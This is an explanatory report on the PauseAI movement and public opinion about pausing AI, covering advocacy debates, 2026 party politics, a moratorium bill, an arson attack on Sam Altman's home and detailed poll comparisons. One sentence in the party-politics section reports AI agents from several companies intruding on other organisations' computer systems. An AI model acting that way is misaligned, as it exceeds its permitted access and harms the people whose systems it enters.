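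Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, attended the Meta protest with a sign that read "Careful Now". He explained his unease to Elmore in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), a conversation that the LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged and published. Miles thought a given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for it felt almost dishonest. Elmore answered that a slogan gives up detail but can still be true. She said people who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option, which she thought mattered more than the exact policy.

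Miles wanted campaigners to keep concerns about dangerous AGI separate from complaints about technology in general. He thought most AI had been beneficial so far, and he warned that an opponent who hears three arguments can answer the weakest one and appear to win. Elmore saw no harm in giving the public several reasons to support a pause.

He then compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. Someone who phrases a claim to win an argument may forget why they chose those words and come to believe the distorted version. He doubted that people could switch safely between the two ways of talking. Elmore thought they could, and that rationalists worried too much about contamination. But she had learned how little control she had over a message. She had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was simple, but someone on Twitter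 implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo raised a related worry about the AI safety community itself. He feared that activism would attract people who saw the problem as hopelessly hard and then opposed the most productive research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. He worked at OpenAI, and added this to his comment after a reader suggested disclosing it. One reply argued that the reverse could happen: technical researchers might make too little progress too slowly, or draw more talent into the race, while campaigners won legislation and large sums for safety. Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated for effect. He asked people to think about how campaigning affects the community's reasoning, not to stop campaigning.

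Elmore's later record gives some support to the concern about accuracy. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform* she acknowledged errors in the description of a later protest, whose demands included one about military work. She had corrected them, but one critic wanted the EA community to have a way to restrain such "unilateral action", and she felt he was accusing her of lying. She blamed the mistake on handling media communications almost alone, and resolved to have her first employee check everything. PauseAI's critics were not always accurate either. One complained that its protesters called the heads of AI companies evil, then conceded that the protesters in the video he cited had only called them reckless.

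Elmore told Miles that the biggest obstacle to advocacy was probably people's fear for their job prospects, though she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Miles called it "straightforward cowardice". A Forum commenter who planned to attend the Meta protest thought he had less to lose than most people in similar positions, because he was less likely to get a job at an AI company or in American AI policy. Some of his funding probably came indirectly from Meta, and he wanted to counteract the bias this might cause. His reasoning suggests that people who hope to work at an AI company or in government stay away from such protests because they have the most to lose. They are also the people whose presence would most impress officials.

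### Party politics by 2026

Trump did not adopt the slogan. In September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". In five polls that year, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Where the pollsters reported results by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

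The protests had also moved to the left. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named the partners for a protest on 20 October 2026, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. A month earlier, Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), published on a conservative blog, had dismissed such protests as a staged panic.

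Elmore's broad coalition also exists, at least on paper. PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Broad coalitions bring the difficulty Miles foresaw. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who attended the London march in February believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but who was otherwise optimistic about AI and considered the complaints about its water use "dumb".

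The critics were right that the parties would begin to divide over AI, but protesters didn't necessarily cause this. A few dozen people outside an office in 2023 can hardly explain a gap in national polls three years later. Trump was defending America's lead over China when he rejected calls for a slower pace. Those calls came from industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after AI agents run by several companies had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. The October walkout may have strengthened the association with the left, but the parties had already begun to divide by then.

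*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to read an invented political statement about AI, automation and the economy, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic and balanced ones made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Views also moved closer together, because each statement had more effect on people who had initially disagreed with it. This is mildly reassuring about polarisation, but the researchers deliberately avoided attributing the statements to real politicians, so the experiment did not test Elmore's fear that people would reject an idea because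 of who supports it.

The question about Microsoft's executives can't be answered with certainty, but insiders kept signing letters. On 28 July 2026, after three years of protests outside AI companies' offices, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. *Suddenly everyone's discovered stationery*, a newsletter article, put the number of signatories at 1,350, including employees and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported that Microsoft had led a different letter four days earlier, defending openly published model weights. Microsoft had commercial reasons for that, and nothing suggests that protesters pushed it to do so.

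### Leicht's critique and the Sanders bill

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of American politics, introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, which would in effect halt the development of more advanced AI. Many campaigners welcomed it as a breakthrough. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and takes catastrophic risks seriously, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that it would hurt their own cause.

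Leicht first objected to the bill's allies. The Republican senator Josh Hawley had expressed sympathy with its concerns, but Leicht thought that agreement between the populist wings of both parties put off the moderates whose votes decide whether a bill passes. Moderates can also easily show that they aren't against technology by condemning such a bill.

Leicht also denied that the radical flank effect would help. It requires moderates who want a milder version of what the radicals want, and he could find none. Within hours, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the idea, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". If moderates did borrow something, he expected them to take the popular complaints about jobs and leave out extinction. A weak climate law still cuts some emissions, but he argued that if only the United States halted AI development, the money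 and talent would move to other countries, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy. He thought politicians would take the easy domestic win before an election and put off the treaty that a safe pause requires. His own plan began with transparency rules and independent audits, much as Clare's had.

Leicht's point about diluted measures is the more serious one for PauseAI, because its members want a global pause and can't control how Congress uses the slogan. His evidence on the radical flank is weaker. Two senators' first reactions are a poor guide to what moderates will propose after a few years, and Extinction Rebellion's demand for 2025 had also looked hopeless.

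It is also unclear how much the protesters influenced the bill. Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Other people also opposed data centres, including local residents and those worried about jobs. The senators who called the idea idiotic were responding to a bill, and they might have said the same without the protests. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would act on AI in any case, and that organised groups would shape what it did. If he is right, staying away wouldn't have protected AI safety from bad allies.

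### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety mostly condemned it too, while many others on social media cheered.

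The attack gave critics only a weak link between PauseAI and violence. Anyone could join the chat group, so posting there doesn't show that PauseAI radicalised him. He could have read in bestselling books that AI will kill everyone. Transformer argued the opposite, that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and pointed out that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. That is also an analogy, and one attack can't settle which view is right. *You can't trust violence*, which considered the AI companies criminally reckless, expressed hope that the recent incidents were isolated and urged the movement to keep rejecting violence publicly.

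Careless talk has done more direct harm, in a case that involved no protest. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public, and parted with him a little over two weeks later because of a remark he had made on a podcast. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI companies' laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

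## What did the 2023 polls show about public support for a pause?

Elmore's case for campaigning relied partly on polls in which most Americans supported a pause. YouGov, a commercial polling company, ran the first on 3 April 2023, less than a week after the pause letter reached the EA Forum. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of the respondents, 69% were in favour, 13% were against and the rest were unsure.

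The question gave only one side of the argument. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people between 7 and 11 April and randomly assigned each person one of three wordings. The first asked only about a six-month pause, and 57% supported it. The second repeated the original text about the letter, and 61% supported a pause. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits, and 60% supported a pause. Elmore's essay and several other accounts give 58% for the first wording, but YouGov's article gives 57%.

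YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. Only about 330 people saw each version, so each figure could be off by around five points, and the poll could not have detected a small effect. Support for the original wording fell by eight points in about a week, more than the difference between any two of the three versions. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came soon after the letter's release. The second survey also asked different questions before the one about a pause.

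### Rethink Priorities' April poll

Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elmore had worked, ran its own poll in April to see whether YouGov's results would hold up under a more neutral question. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, analysed answers from 2,444 American adults. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid each about 93 cents. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", to avoid over-recruiting people with a special interest in AI. Respondents also had to pass two checks that they were reading the questions.

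People who take paid online surveys are not representative of the country. To correct for this, Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method also used in election forecasting. They first modeled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The model predicts an answer for every combination of these characteristics, such as a Republican woman over 65 in Ohio without a degree. They then used census data to work out how many American adults fit each combination, and averaged the predictions, weighted by those numbers. If a sample has too many young graduates, the weighting stops them from counting for more than their share of the population.

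The method can't correct for differences that the model leaves out. For example, people who join a survey site may think differently about technology from others of the same age and income. Elsey and Moss tested the most obvious problem, internet use, by reweighting the sample to account for how often people went online, and the results hardly changed. Infrequent users were, if anything, more concerned about AI. The poll could not reach people who never go online, about 7% of American adults.

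Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and the oldest age group was the most supportive. They found no clear difference between the parties.

Regulation was more popular. Seventy percent of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% did not. Support was higher among Democrats. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January and found 55% in favour and 41% against.

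The other answers suggest that few people thought much about AI. In daily life, 72% said they worried about its negative effects only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty years. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI, 8% chose a pandemic and 42% chose nuclear war.

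Forty-eight percent of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good. Monmouth had found 9% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm, but it had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspected that this phrase made people imagine something hostile. They also worried that some respondents were giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot to an unfamiliar question. They expected the public to welcome well-designed regulation but thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal.

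### How much the question mattered

The third pause figure often cited in the debate came from the AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson founded to campaign for regulation against catastrophic risks from AI. The institute commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters in July 2023. Its *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reported that 49% wanted a legally mandated pause on AI research and 25% opposed one.

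Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, makes the polls easier to compare:

| Poll (2023) | What people read | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, with the letter's argument | 69% | 13% | +56 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same wording | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | With the letter's argument and its critics' | 60% | 20% | +40 |
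| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Pause, with leaders for and against | 51% | 25% | +26 |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% | +24 |

Supporters outnumber opponents in every row, but the margin in the first row is more than twice the margin in the last. Some of this gap is probably a framing effect, which occurs when the wording of a question, or the information given with it, changes people's answers. YouGov wrote that "more than 1,000" technology leaders had signed the letter, while Elsey and Moss wrote "some" and added that other technology leaders disagreed. The AI Policy Institute specified that the law would force companies to stop. But the polls also differed in date, sample and method. Only YouGov's second survey assigned wordings at random, and it found the smallest differences.

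None of these questions described the indefinite global halt that PauseAI wanted. The AI Policy Institute's question comes closest because it involved compulsion, and it had the lowest net support. In the same survey, 65% wanted companies to demonstrate that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% were opposed. This net figure of +54 supports Stephen Clare's view that campaigners would do better to ask for strict rules.

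The results also depended on which answers a poll offered. When the polling firm Public First included the option of continuing AI development at about the same pace, 39% chose it, while 33% wanted development to be slower and 11% faster. When the AI Policy Institute offered only slowing down or speeding up, 72% chose slowing down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a figure in between, with 49% of respondents in 2023 calling the pace too fast, 30% calling it fine and 2.5% too slow. Many people seem to have had no objection to the current pace, but to have chosen slowing down when a poll didn't let them say so.

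### The CAIS statement and the average American's risk of extinction

In June, Elsey and Moss followed up with *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), for which they showed 2,407 adults the Center for AI Safety's statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They recruited and modelled this sample as they had in April. They found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Worry had barely changed since April, and 68% still worried only a little or not at all.

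They also asked for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, which better reflects the typical American's view than the mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would say there was no chance at all.

The three figures differ because the answers are skewed. Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%. The most common answer is 1%, the middle one is 15% and the mean is 26%, the same as in the poll, although three of the five gave a much lower number. A few very high answers pull the mean up, and no answer can go below zero to balance them. Elsey and Moss advised showing the whole distribution when reporting such estimates. They also doubted that people who give a probability always understand what it implies.

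Even the median may be too high. Another 2023 survey found a median of 1%, and people who really put the risk from AI at 15% would be unlikely to rank it below so many other threats. YouGov took the results of its second April survey as a sign that merely naming a possible cause of extinction makes people more likely to express concern. Concern about extinction from any cause should be at least as high as concern about one cause, but only 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

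Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Moss and Sleegers (2023) sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI, stressed its benefits or said it lacked the intelligence or feelings to do harm.

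Many objected to comparing AI with threats such as nuclear war rather than to action on AI. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction but wanted careful monitoring, or worried about governments using AI against their own people. Moss and Sleegers suggested that the comparison might provoke a backlash, although they couldn't tell whether it made anyone less concerned about AI. They were also struck by how many people concluded that, because AI wasn't dangerous yet, nobody needed to act now. Campaigners who want a pause before AI becomes dangerous need to persuade this group that waiting is risky.

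### What was this support worth?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had posted the pause letter on the Forum, reviewed about 28 surveys for the research group AI Impacts. The review, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), concludes that concern was high and that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development, though not a ban. But fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. People thought most readily of misinformation, automation and the loss of privacy, and less readily of losing control of AI, the danger that most concerned PauseAI.

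He also warned that the AI Policy Institute was an advocacy organisation and that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities might have agendas as well. An agenda can affect which questions pollsters ask and which results they publicise, but it doesn't make an answer false, and the institute hired YouGov to collect its data. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) compares the 72% of voters who preferred slowing AI down with 8% who preferred speeding it up. According to Stein-Perlman's list, the second figure should be 12%, and the 8% comes from a different question, on which 82% wanted to go slowly. The announcement also gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. These small errors don't change the overall result.

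In the Forum's comparison with factory farming, where support for a ban apparently fell from almost half to about 15% on replication, the two figures come from different questions. The replication, Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, asked about banning slaughterhouses. The Sentience Institute's original poll also asked about slaughterhouses, and 43% supported a ban when people with no opinion were included. The fair comparison is therefore 43% with 15.7%, which is still a very large drop.

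Rethink Priorities had changed the question to explain what a slaughterhouse is, give an argument for and against the ban, and ask people to explain their answer. In an earlier trial with 700 people, support was 20.4% when people weren't asked to explain their answer and 7.9% when they were, although both estimates were so uncertain that the real difference could be small. An independent team that had repeated the original poll found that over a quarter of those who supported a ban had not realised it would leave them without meat. In the original poll, 97% had also agreed that eating meat was a personal choice. The 15.7% comes from a larger survey about rodent poison, and Elmore co-authored that study.

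The researcher who expected a smaller gap for AI gave two reasons. First, most people who say they would ban factory farming also eat its products, whereas a pause would not take away anything people already use. Second, people face more social pressure to disapprove of factory farming than to support a pause. The polls offer some evidence for the first reason. In YouGov's second survey, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, although they were also more likely to oppose one.

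Support for a pause had also passed part of the test that the slaughterhouse ban failed, staying at 60% when YouGov presented both sides and at 51% when Elsey and Moss did. A fall like the ban's, from 57% to 15%, therefore looks unlikely. But the pause polls didn't present any serious downside for the respondent, such as higher prices or a lead for China, or ask respondents to justify their answers. They also measured agreement with an idea that the pollsters had suggested. The AI Policy Institute itself admitted in 2023 that AI was less salient than other political issues, meaning that people cared less about it when unprompted.

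### Was American opinion unusual?

A commenter on Elmore's essay objected that American polls were a poor guide to world opinion, which matters for a pause that has to be global. In surveys by the polling company Ipsos, the United States was among the countries where people were least likely to agree that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The more pessimistic countries also contain a fairly small share of the world's people.

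Elmore replied that she was writing about American advocacy and that the United States would lead on policy. She also thought the Ipsos question missed the point, because people could believe, as she did, that today's AI products did more good than harm and still fear what companies would build next. Another commenter noticed that European attitudes in the same data were close to American ones and hoped for similar support there, but was less hopeful about China, where censorship would make campaigning difficult.

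Other surveys support this commenter's view of Europe. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) reported in *Preliminary survey results* that Americans and Europeans overwhelmingly agreed that AI needs careful management. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the number of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. The objection is still serious for a global pause, because public opinion in America and Europe doesn't show whether people in China or India would accept one.

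### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Support for a pause was still high in 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that, of 1,509 American adults surveyed that summer, 67% favoured temporarily pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% were opposed. Net support was +51, close to YouGov's first result. Like YouGov's first question, Verasight's mentioned experts who had proposed a pause but nobody who opposed it. It also tied the pause to regulation, so some of the 67% may have mainly wanted the regulations.

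When pollsters let people choose between policies, safety rules were more popular than more drastic options. In an AI Policy Institute poll for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% supported mandating safety measures and requiring a government board to approve advanced models before companies deployed them. Only 7% preferred to leave developers unregulated. The public preferred a ban on AI development to no regulation.

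The institute tested this more thoroughly in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute's fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters wanted AI to be deployed safely, with neither an outright ban nor a free hand for the industry. The institute's 2023 poll showed much the same pattern. This is awkward for PauseAI, although many voters might accept a temporary pause as a way to get those standards.

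Concern about AI has grown, but it is harder to tell how far people would act on it. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* reports that Americans worried more about AI in 2025 than in 2023. Worry tended to be more common among women, Democrats and people on lower incomes. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", though ticking a word takes little conviction. Peskowitz and Law (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, complained that few surveys had tracked opinion on AI consistently over time, which makes changes in opinion difficult to measure.

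A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Majorities across the political spectrum also said that the government had done too little about AI. People may object to a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills, so the 49% can't be counted as support for a pause. But residents can try to block a data centre, and their opposition may affect AI companies sooner than national majority support for a pause, which few people base their vote on.
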